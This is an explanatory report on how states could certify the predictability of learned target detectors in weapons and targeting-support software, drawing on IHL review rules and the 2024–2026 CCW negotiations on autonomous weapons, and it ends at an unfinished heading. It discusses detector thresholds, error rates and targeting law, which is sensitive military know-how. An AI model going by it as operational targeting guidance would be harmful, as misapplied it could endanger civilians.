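# Certifying the Predictability of Learned Components in Weapons and Targeting Software

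## Learned components in targeting and the meaning of predictability

Armed forces use software to detect, identify and rank possible targets. Some of this software contains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to example data instead of writing rules by hand. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data in this way. Before a state puts one into a weapon, or into a tool that recommends targets, someone has to judge whether people can foresee its behaviour and effects well enough for its use to be lawful and safe. Engineers provide test results and sometimes proofs, lawyers apply the law of armed conflict, and an official has to approve or refuse. Established methods for certifying software are of limited help because they were developed for code that people wrote and other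 people could read.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. A hypothetical one carries a camera and a detector that marks armoured military vehicles, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. The detector marks 95% of the armoured vehicles that come into view (its detection rate) and 2% of the civilian vehicles (its false-positive rate). Both rates are per vehicle, not per video frame, so a delivery van that stays in view for ten seconds counts once. The detector would miss about five of every 100 armoured vehicles and wrongly mark about 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles.

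### How a detector turns an image into a mark

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an object in a computer image as a large three-dimensional series of numbers corresponding to pixels. A detector passes these numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, often replacing negative values with zero. With that step, a layer with input *x* computes max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold the weights. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of texture, and later ones to combinations of these.

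The network finally gives a raw number *z* for each candidate box in the image and each category of object. A function then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1, for instance *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns *z* = 2 into a score of about 0.88. The output for one object is a box, a label ("armoured vehicle") and a score.

Training sets the weights. Developers collect images in which people have already boxed and labelled the objects, and they choose a loss function, which measures how far the scores lie from the labels. A common choice charges −ln *s* when the box does hold an armoured vehicle and −ln(1 − *s*) when it does not. A score of 0.88 then costs about 0.13 on a tank and about 2.1 on a farm tractor. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

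*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η is the step size. The program repeats this update on successive batches of images, often many thousands of times.

Nobody writes down what an armoured vehicle looks like. Training can pick up any regularity in the pictures that lowers the loss, which may not be the one a person would choose. The ICRC gives the example of a classifier trained on cats sitting on chairs, which may then recognise cats only on chairs, or label a chair as a cat. A vehicle detector trained mostly on photographs from firing ranges could similarly come to depend on churned mud. Developers usually freeze the weights before deployment, because training that continues in use tends to add errors. The detector in the example is frozen.

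Developers set a decision threshold, and the detector marks every object that scores at or above it. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more armoured vehicles but also marks more civilian ones. For example, lowering it might raise the detection rate from 95% to 98% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 6%. The right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is, which developers cannot learn by examining the network. The ICRC notes that cars with automated driving have had accidents of both kinds. Some braked hard for hazards that were not there, and in a fatal crash in 2018 the system failed to identify a pedestrian.

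A score of 0.88 can safely be read as an 88% chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if someone has compared scores with outcomes and found that they match. Even then, the match holds only for images like those in the comparison. The score also differs from the 95% detection rate, which describes many vehicles and does not directly measure the chance that the object in the box is one.

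### Where the component sits

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In such a weapon, a camera supplies images, a detector marks objects in them, tracking software follows a marked object from frame to frame, a further rule determines whether to engage, and guidance steers the munition. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that the same perception software may serve both navigation and target recognition, so a fault in it can affect both where the weapon goes and what it strikes.

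Autonomy in targeting does not require learned components. A 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and 50 used automatic target recognition to support a human operator. The autonomous weapons generally used simple hand-written rules. For example, an air-defence system fires when an incoming object's speed and trajectory fall within set limits, and some loitering weapons home in on a stored radar signature. According to Kwik and Van Engers, designers turn to learned components because the task is difficult and the surroundings are disordered. Programmers have no comparably simple rule for recognising a tank half-hidden by trees, seen from any angle in any light, and models that can handle such variety tend to be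 harder to interpret.

The same detector could also run inside targeting decision-support software, where it would process drone video and put its marks on an analyst's screen or into a ranked list. A person would then decide what to do about them. The weights, the threshold and the 2% would be the same, but that person would have to accept a false mark before it did any harm. In the munition's autonomous mode, a false mark could lead directly to an attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how giving an opaque object-identification system authority over engagement turns its mistakes into mistaken attacks, some of which nobody may be able to foresee. Approval therefore has to attach to a component in a particular system and use, not to the network file alone.

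### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Predictability is how well people can foresee a system's behaviour and effects in the circumstances of its use. Reliability is how consistently the system performs its intended function under stated conditions. A system can have either one without the other. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) observes that failure can itself be predictable. For example, a detector that misses every tank under a camouflage net would be useless against those tanks, but its failure would be entirely foreseeable. The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine to show that a weapon can be highly reliable but unpredictable. A mine may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, but whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or when.

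The ICRC describes the mine using two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of activating the system in a given circumstance. The mine is predictable only in the narrow sense. So is a loitering weapon that attacks radars, because its user knows exactly what kind of signal triggers it but not which radar it will strike, where, or whether civilians will be nearby. Both devices are simple, so the difficulty of predicting their outcomes cannot come from sophisticated software. Learned components make the process hard to know as well.

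Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system behaves as it does. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs it with predictability, meaning that a military AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow. The ICRC's narrow sense of predictability partly overlaps with understandability. The terms are still worth separating, because a tester can measure how often a detector errs without knowing why, and even an engineer who fully understands the mechanism may not know what conditions it will encounter. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by the organisation Article 36, argue that the user in particular has to understand the system. This is a stronger requirement than understanding by the developer, and giving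 the user a sheet of test results does not satisfy it.

Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "predictable" seems to come from people predicting different things. Some are predicting a single output, such as whether a detector will mark the van in a particular image. Others are predicting an error rate, such as how many of the next thousand civilian vehicles it will mark. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) deals largely with the second kind of prediction, since it is concerned with anticipating indicators such as performance and safety. Someone who knows that the detector marks 2% of civilian vehicles can expect about 20 marks in a thousand, but can't tell which 20 vehicles it will mark. An error rate measured in trials also applies in combat only to the extent that the conditions are similar. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will not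 always perform in use exactly as they did in testing.

The effects of an attack also depend on which vehicles are in the area, who is near them, where the munition strikes and what its warhead does. Suppose the detector wrongly marks exactly 2% of civilian vehicles. The same detector would then wrongly mark no vehicles over a desert with no civilian traffic, and one on average over a road that fifty civilian vehicles use during the flight. Even a perfect detector would leave the effects uncertain, because a correctly marked tank may be parked beside a clinic. The ICRC therefore looks to limits on the task, area, duration and environment to make consequences more foreseeable. These limits restrict how the weapon is used and do not change the network.

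A learned component can be unpredictable without being random. A frozen detector on fixed hardware and software will normally return the same score for the same image every time. Its user still cannot say in advance what it will do, most obviously because the image does not exist when the munition is launched. An engineer who has every weight is only somewhat better placed, since she generally has to run the network on an image to find its output. She could not tabulate the outputs beforehand either, because a greyscale patch of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^10,000 possible contents, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Hand-written software also faces huge input spaces, but a reader can often use its rules to predict a whole class of cases. If the code fires only above a certain speed, for example, nothing slower will trigger it. A detector's weights seldom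 provide such a rule. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, accordingly define predictability by whether people can foresee outcomes at the time of deployment, not by whether the outcomes follow logically from the system's workings. On their account, a system with no design errors can still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseen.

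*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) objects that a requirement of predictability is open to interpretation, and that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The first objection is fair. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the 2020 press release for Holland Michel's study, similarly complained that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability. But the requirement can be kept if it states what must be predicted, by whom and how accurately. On the second objection, predictability does not prevent a weapon from being used in an unlawful attack, but it does allow a commander who wants to stay within the law to know what launching the weapon is likely to do.

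### Verification, validation, certification and legal review

Verification and validation are easy to confuse. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. For the munition, testers would check whether the detector marks at least 95% of armoured vehicles and at most 2% of civilian ones under the conditions named in the specification. Validation checks whether the specification fits the real task. If the specification counts every armoured vehicle as a target and the area contains armoured ambulances, the detector can meet every requirement and the weapon will still be unfit for use there.

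Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product complies with a stated standard, and its worth depends on what the standard covers. Legal review is a state's own assessment of whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to carry out this review. A reviewer uses the results of verification and validation without repeating the work. *AI, the Box, and the Black*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, lists test reports among the reviewer's inputs. It also notes that states traditionally do not acquire weapons that fail to comply with their law, so commanders can trust that issued weapons are lawful. With AI, states will probably come to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. A commander may then receive a weapon that is lawful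 only under certain conditions, and will have to know what those conditions are.

### Why aviation's method does not carry over

Civil aviation has the best-known method for assuring software on which lives depend. Its standard, DO-178C, shows what strong assurance looks like, although it does not cover weapons. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. For example, an autopilot may be required to disengage when the pilot presses a button. Developers break that requirement into detailed ones, write the code to implement them and link each requirement to tests. Tracing lets developers find code that meets no requirement, which does not belong in the aircraft, and requirements they have not yet implemented.

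*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. The claim does not cover software that correctly carries out a mistaken requirement, which would be a failure of validation rather than of the software.

When the method is applied to the munition, the link between requirement and code breaks almost at once. The requirement is to mark armoured vehicles, but it is implemented in weights, perhaps millions of them, and no line of code states what a tank is. No reviewer can point to a weight and name the requirement it serves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) likewise argues that neither the training process nor the weights follow from the requirements document. It quotes CoDANN II, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company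 Daedalean, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

Test coverage also fails, but in a way that is harder to notice. DO-178C requires developers to show that their tests exercise the structure of the code, down to the individual conditions within decisions for the most critical software. In hand-written code, an unexercised branch is a useful warning. But the code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplications and additions, and almost any image exercises nearly all of it. A developer could report close to full coverage after testing a handful of images and still not know whether the detector confuses combine harvesters with tanks.

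Attitudes to error also differ. Under DO-178C, an error in the code is a defect to find and remove. The munition's detector enters service with a known 5% miss rate and 2% false-positive rate, and no one can fix these errors by deleting faulty lines of code.

Parts of the aviation method still apply. Ordinary software loads the image, does the arithmetic and passes on the result, and developers can trace and test that software in the usual way. For the learned part, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* summarises guidelines that EASA and Daedalean developed using a runway detector. The guidelines divide verification among the data, the learning process and the finished model. Data should be traceable to their origins and cover the intended operating conditions, and training should be repeatable.

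A joint European and American working group has been turning such ideas into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's development process as W-shaped, with one V-shaped cycle for designing and validating the model and a second for implementing it and verifying it on the target hardware, with heavy reliance on DO-178C. In August 2026, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) still cited the standard as a 2025 open consultation. The second cycle can show that the chip in the munition computes the same function as the developer's model. Judging whether that function distinguishes tanks from tractors often enough requires data, statistics and a required success rate written down in advance.

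## What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), limits how the parties to a war may fight. A developer might look there first for the success rate a detector must reach. The most relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which added detailed rules on attacks to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its Article 36 applies while a state is developing or buying the loitering munition, and Articles 51 and 57 apply when someone plans to launch it.

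### What Articles 36, 51 and 57 require

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that reviewers should bar a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances and attach conditions to one that would be unlawful only in some. He suggests limiting AI-enabled systems to defensive use, confining them to stable and predictable surroundings, or keeping them under direct human control throughout. A reviewer could, for example, permit the munition over open desert and forbid it over a road that civilians use. If no condition is technically possible or adequate, the reviewer may conclude that the armed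 forces cannot deploy the system.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. It covers attackers who do not aim at a specific military objective, such as gunners who shell a town blindly. It also covers means of combat that cannot be aimed at one, such as a rocket that can hit nothing smaller than a city, and means whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, such as a germ that spreads from soldiers to everyone else. The munition can hit whichever vehicle it picks, but it is uncertain whether its user has aimed it at a specific objective when she does not know which vehicle that will be, and whether she can limit its effects. Article 51(5) adds the proportionality rule, which treats an attack as indiscriminate if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be excessive in relation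 to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack if they should expect excessive harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This is hard to do if nobody is watching the munition's camera. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

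### Why the law contains no error rate

None of these articles contains a percentage. Words such as "feasible", "expected" and "excessive" apply to the facts of a particular attack, so the same detector can pass in one attack and fail in another. Over the road with fifty civilian vehicles, the detector can be expected to mark one wrongly, and in autonomous mode the munition could then strike a family car. If the commander had a second weapon that could destroy the same tanks with half as many wrong marks, she would have reason under Article 57 to choose it, and 2% would look too high. If her only alternative were an artillery barrage that would flatten the houses along the road, the munition might be the most careful choice, although she could still be obliged not to attack. The military advantage varies too, since halting an armoured column on its way into a town is worth more than destroying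 one tank awaiting repairs. Any single percentage in the treaty would be too strict for some of these cases and too lax for others.

Wrong marks also fit awkwardly into the proportionality rule, which covers civilian harm that accompanies an attack on a military objective, such as the death of a passing driver when a tank explodes. A strike on a wrongly marked delivery van hits no military objective, so the duty to verify targets fits better. When a human gunner makes such a mistake, lawyers generally ask whether it was reasonable on the information available. But the munition's commander knows the false-positive rate before launch, so she can expect about one mistake over the busy road without knowing which vehicle it will involve. It is less clear how the law should classify a mistake foreseen only as a statistic. A reviewer who adds the expected deaths to the proportionality calculation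 is assuming that the proportionality rule covers them.

### From foreseeing effects to using predictable weapons

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports a warning from the ICRC that difficulties in predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law, particularly the rules that protect civilians. One could go further and argue that the law already forbids the use of unpredictable weapons, because a commander has to judge the expected harm before she attacks and nobody can form a sound expectation about an unpredictable weapon.

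The premise about the commander's judgement is right. Someone who launched the munition without knowing what it might strike would not have made the assessment that Article 57 demands, and the rule would be pointless if ignorance of one's own weapon were an excuse. The premise about unpredictable weapons is weaker, because a commander can have a sound expectation without predicting everything the weapon does. The munition has one warhead and can strike only once. If reconnaissance has found nothing in a stretch of desert except an enemy armoured column, the commander can foresee the result well enough from what she knows about the area instead of the detector's error rate.

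But a limit on the harm is not always enough. A munition might pick a vehicle at random from a road carrying nine civilian cars and one tank. The commander could work out the most people that one warhead might kill, and the number might be small, but she could not claim to have directed the attack at the tank. A predictable mechanism is not always enough either, as the landmine and the radar-seeking weapon show.

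The argument therefore supports a narrower duty, which is to use a weapon only where people can foresee its effects well enough to make the judgements that Articles 51 and 57 require. If there is no such place, the weapon should fail its Article 36 review. Most weapons will be suitable in some places but not others, and the reviewer's job is to describe the difference in terms a commander can apply.

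Buchan asks for more than this. He puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that an AI-enabled system is explainable, predictable and secure, and would have reviewers impose strict conditions if the experts cannot. He argues that even if a system has an excellent record of distinguishing combatants from civilians, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" without a sound technical explanation. That seems too strong where the trials are large and closely resemble the intended use, because luck does not explain an error rate that stays near 2% over tens of thousands of vehicles. His argument is stronger when the munition is used somewhere new, because the reviewer then needs a reason to think the rate will carry over. Still, none of the three articles requires an explanation of the network for its use to be lawful.

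### Who has these duties

Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined it. States that have not joined, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, can still have similar duties under customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The rules on attacks are fairly similar for members and non-members. At United Nations talks in September 2026, for example, the US delegation referred to distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilians and attack only the former), proportionality and precautions in attack as existing rules. The duty to review new weapons is more contested.

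Article 36 is hard to show to be custom because so many states have joined the protocol. Little practice remains outside the treaty from which to infer an independent rule, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes addressed it by treating very wide and representative participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. Buchan adds that a duty to review weapons appeared in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a century before the protocol, and that its repetition in successive treaties strengthens the case for customary status.

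He then gives two reasons for doubt. First, a 2019 count he cites found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, so many parties to the protocol are probably not conducting the reviews it requires. Second, the practice of non-members, which should carry particular weight, does not support a customary duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel has praised reviews as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means, but has not called them a customary duty.

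The ICRC instead relies on Article 1, which all four Geneva Conventions share. It obliges states to respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, and in the ICRC's view that includes reviewing new weapons. Buchan agrees that a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it fields weapons without checking them. But he thinks the resulting duty is narrower than Article 36, because it requires a check only before fielding and only against the law of armed conflict. Article 36 requires the state to start during study and development, and to consider every rule of international law that applies to the state.

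Whether a state has joined the protocol is a poor guide to whether it reviews its weapons. Ukraine's delegation said at the September talks that some non-members have effective review procedures while some members have none, and it called review an "emerging standard". Outsiders can seldom check, because states usually keep the reviews secret. The US armed forces would review the munition anyway, but the legal status of the duty matters more for a state that has neither joined the protocol nor adopted a policy of its own. It also affects the scope of a review, since a state that acts only on policy can decide for itself what the policy covers.

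### Whether targeting software needs a review

The detector inside the munition is easy to classify as part of the weapon. Buchan asks whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon, and cites an example from the Netherlands and Switzerland in which a state acquires a targeting sensor as part of a missile system. Reviewers of the missile have to consider the sensor. Buchan also treats all of Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, as one weapon system, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to engaging it. The munition has the same kind of chain from camera to warhead.

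Targeting decision-support software is harder to classify, because a person decides whether to act on its output. Buchan relies on the category of "means" of warfare, which many lawyers now define as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He applies this definition to three systems Israel used in its war with Hamas. According to the press reports he cites, Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the results and officers make the final decisions. Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare and need a review, because they help people identify enemy forces and structures. He would exclude software that maps the battlefield or helps aircraft and ships navigate.

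Buchan also describes the narrower approach of the United States, which reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", not all means and methods of warfare. A 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly injure or damage. Software that gives an analyst a ranked list of vehicles does neither directly, so a reviewer who applied that definition could exclude it. Attacks based on the list would still have to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but nobody would necessarily have checked, before the armed forces adopted the software, whether its error rate allows analysts to comply with them.

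Klonowska, a legal scholar whose 2020 article Buchan cites, reaches nearly the same conclusion as he does, but for a different reason. She implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but concludes that they need a review because they are at least methods of warfare. A method is a general practice of using weapons on the battlefield, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than one unit's tactics. If that is the right category, a reviewer would presumably examine both the software and the practice of attacking from machine-ranked lists, including how long analysts spend on each entry.

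Buchan and Klonowska have the stronger position, at least for software that proposes targets. The detector makes the same mistakes on a screen as in the munition, and a review ought to examine, among other things, whether a person catches them. Buchan's exclusion of maps and navigation is harder to apply. Kwik and Van Engers observed that perception software can serve navigation and target recognition at once, and a commander may use a map that marks clinics to estimate civilian harm. Buchan also quotes a test under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information "used in the targeting process". Some maps would meet that test. How people will use software is therefore a better guide to whether it needs a review than what kind of product it is. Updates raise another difficulty because states disagree about which changes turn a reviewed system into a new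 one.

### How predictability entered and left the UN drafts

Diplomats have been trying to agree on rules specifically for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group had no mandate to decide whether the instrument would be binding.

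GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit an attack with such a weapon if, in the circumstances, its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent that IHL requires. The word "limited" follows Article 51(4). "Anticipated" does not appear there, although the proportionality rule has always depended on anticipation. Because the clause refers to the circumstances of use, it would not ban a type of weapon outright, so using the munition could be lawful over the desert but unlawful over the road.

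The same draft contained more practical measures. States were to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. They were also to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations, through means such as testing and realistic simulations. But the draft did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation on 28 January objected to the loss of previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation also wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems.

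The four ideas returned in a draft final report, which the group received on 7 July according to the document list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2026). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function. In particular, the functions that identify, select and engage targets were to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit was now in paragraph 32. In the ICRC's view, the two provisions together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. In early August the chair proposed removing "adequately" from the predictability paragraph and extending the requirement to cover the weapon's effects as well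 as its operation.

### The September dispute

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The fullest public account of the discussion comes from machine-made transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which are not official records. They are good enough to establish a delegation's position but not its exact words. Paragraph numbers also need checking, because the chair's August suggestions renumbered the July draft's paragraph 39(c) as 40(c).

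Russia objected that it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms undefined. Pakistan replied with the most developed defence of these three properties and a fourth, reliability. It argued that a person deciding whether an attack will be lawful must be able to anticipate the system's behaviour (predictability) and needs the system to behave that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, investigators cannot establish what happened or hold anyone accountable unless the system is traceable and explainable. Pakistan's distinction between the needs before and after an attack is useful because evidence that serves one purpose may be of little use for the other. For example, a commander can learn what to expect from test results that don't explain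 to an investigator why the munition struck a particular van.

The United Kingdom conceded part of Russia's point. According to the United Nations transcript of a later sitting, its delegate acknowledged that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning, although engineers and policymakers use them widely. She said traceability generally concerns the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. She thought this close enough to explainability for the draft to mention only explainability. The UK wanted to keep "predictable", with "sufficiently" in front of it.

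Several states wanted an adverb of that kind. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems, and that the chair's version, read literally, could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. Singapore supported restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia explained that the adverb should mean predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement on which compliance with the law depends.

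Türkiye was right about the chair's version. The detector has a known false-positive rate of 2%, and even its developer cannot foresee every mark, so an unqualified requirement of predictability might rule it out everywhere or might mean nothing. But the word "adequately" helps little by itself, because everyone can agree to it while imagining a different threshold. Australia's proposal is more useful because it ties the threshold to a decision that someone has to make.

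The United States objected instead to the prohibition in paragraph 32. It said the language was unclear and duplicated paragraph 35, on compliance with international humanitarian law in general. It could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects but would not support a new prohibition on conduct that existing prohibitions already cover. It also rejected any abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, because it said no such norm exists, and proposed tying understanding to compliance with the rules on attack. Under this proposal, testers would assess the reliability of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.

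The ICRC's own description of paragraph 32 gives the US objection some support. If the paragraph puts an existing prohibition into practice, it should forbid little or nothing new. It would still be useful, because Article 51(4) applies to every weapon, while a paragraph written for weapons that choose their own targets would direct reviewers to the judgement that these weapons make difficult. The US is presumably concerned that later readers would assume a separate prohibition must forbid something extra.

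### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. Delegates' reactions, recorded in another United Nations transcript, give a partial picture of it. Peru welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability. Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same status as those three, and that the chair had deleted paragraph 34 of the earlier draft, which would have restricted the manufacture and acquisition of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The prohibition in paragraph 32 probably survived, because the United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye included it the next day in a list of paragraphs that used the word "must". Türkiye said that it understood all of these paragraphs to reflect existing obligations, and to apply to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It added that accepting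 them did not mean recognising them as customary law.

The group adopted its report by consensus later on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. UNODA now lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which is the version to quote because the July paragraphs and the draft of 3 September may not match it. In den Bosch summarised the outcome the following week, in a session covered by the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. His summary is close to wording the United States had proposed, and it does not mention predictability. Austria complained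 at the same session that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The report recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the group to develop an instrument. According to a second report by A News, the group may also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) identifies these three countries as the main opponents and their opposition as the chief reason for the lack of consensus.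 Neither A News's report on the closing press conference nor the Associated Press report carried by WFTV mentions an endorsement of the elements. The elements are best treated as nonbinding text that the expert group agreed. A lawyer who reviews the munition now has to apply the existing rules.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to adopt a binding instrument that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict all others. One restriction, proposed in its August working paper, would limit these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The limit would exclude a bus that soldiers borrow, which is a military objective only while they use it and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The munition's detector is designed to detect armoured military vehicles, most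 of which would fall within the limit. However, it may not distinguish a troop carrier from an armoured ambulance, which the law protects.

The scope of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would depend heavily on how states defined "unpredictable". If they meant that nobody can work out in advance which objects the weapon will mark, the ban could cover the munition everywhere, even in the empty desert. If they meant that nobody can foresee and limit the weapon's effects where a commander intends to use it, the ban would permit the munition in the desert and might forbid it over the busy road, much as Articles 51 and 57 already do.

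## Turning the legal standard into a requirement that can be tested

Testers cannot measure whether people foresee a weapon's effects "well enough", so they need a written requirement that specifies the conditions, the objects to detect, how to count errors and how many are allowed. For the munition, the requirement might be that in daylight over open country the detector shall mark at least 95% of armoured military vehicles and at most 2% of civilian ones. Deriving this requirement from Articles 51 and 57 involves several choices, some of which are legal or military judgements even though they all look technical.

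### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the developer claims the two rates hold. For the munition, it would cover terrain, season, time of day, visibility, the camera and its height and angle, the types of vehicle, how much of a vehicle trees may hide, and countermeasures such as nets and smoke. A commander should be able to check each condition before launch. For example, she can use a weather report to check whether visibility exceeds five kilometres, but "good visibility" is too vague to check.

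The staff who will use the weapon should draft the envelope, because they know where they expect to fight. Engineers should then narrow it to what their data can support. Lawyers need to see it too. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on weapons reviews, argues that lawyers must know how a weapon will be used to help write useful guidelines for operators.

An envelope wide enough to cover every situation may not be achievable. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, reports that a learning system able to handle every eventuality could need "impossibly" large data sets, even in fairly stable surroundings. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* records a warning from a speaker named Hagström that a system soon becomes unpredictable outside its "design space".

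If nobody writes down the envelope, it defaults to the conditions shown in the training pictures, and a commander may take the 2% for a fixed property of the weapon. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* treats reliability as a judgement about a context of use, which a single score for a generic operation cannot express.

### Targets and non-targets

Lawyers and intelligence staff have to decide which objects belong to the target class. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates this legal step from choosing the features that a person or machine will use to recognise members of the class. Some features are the facts that make an object a lawful target, while others are proxies that tend to accompany those facts. For example, a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is a proxy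 for that membership.

The munition's detector responds only to how a vehicle looks from the air, but the vehicle's legal status depends on whose it is and what it does. Both armies in Ukraine have used the T-72 tank, so a detector that recognised T-72s perfectly would mark tanks on both sides. Either another part of the system must tell friend from enemy, or the envelope must exclude areas where friendly tanks operate.

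The non-target class needs as much care. "Civilian vehicles" leaves out armoured ambulances and peacekeepers' armoured cars. Adding them to the class is not enough if the requirement states only an average. Suppose testers show the detector 1,000 protected vehicles, ten of which are armoured ambulances, and it marks all ten ambulances and ten of the other 990. It meets a 2% limit even though it marked every ambulance. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit for ambulances. An army lorry raises the opposite problem, because marking one is an error under the specification but may be lawful.

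### What counts as one error

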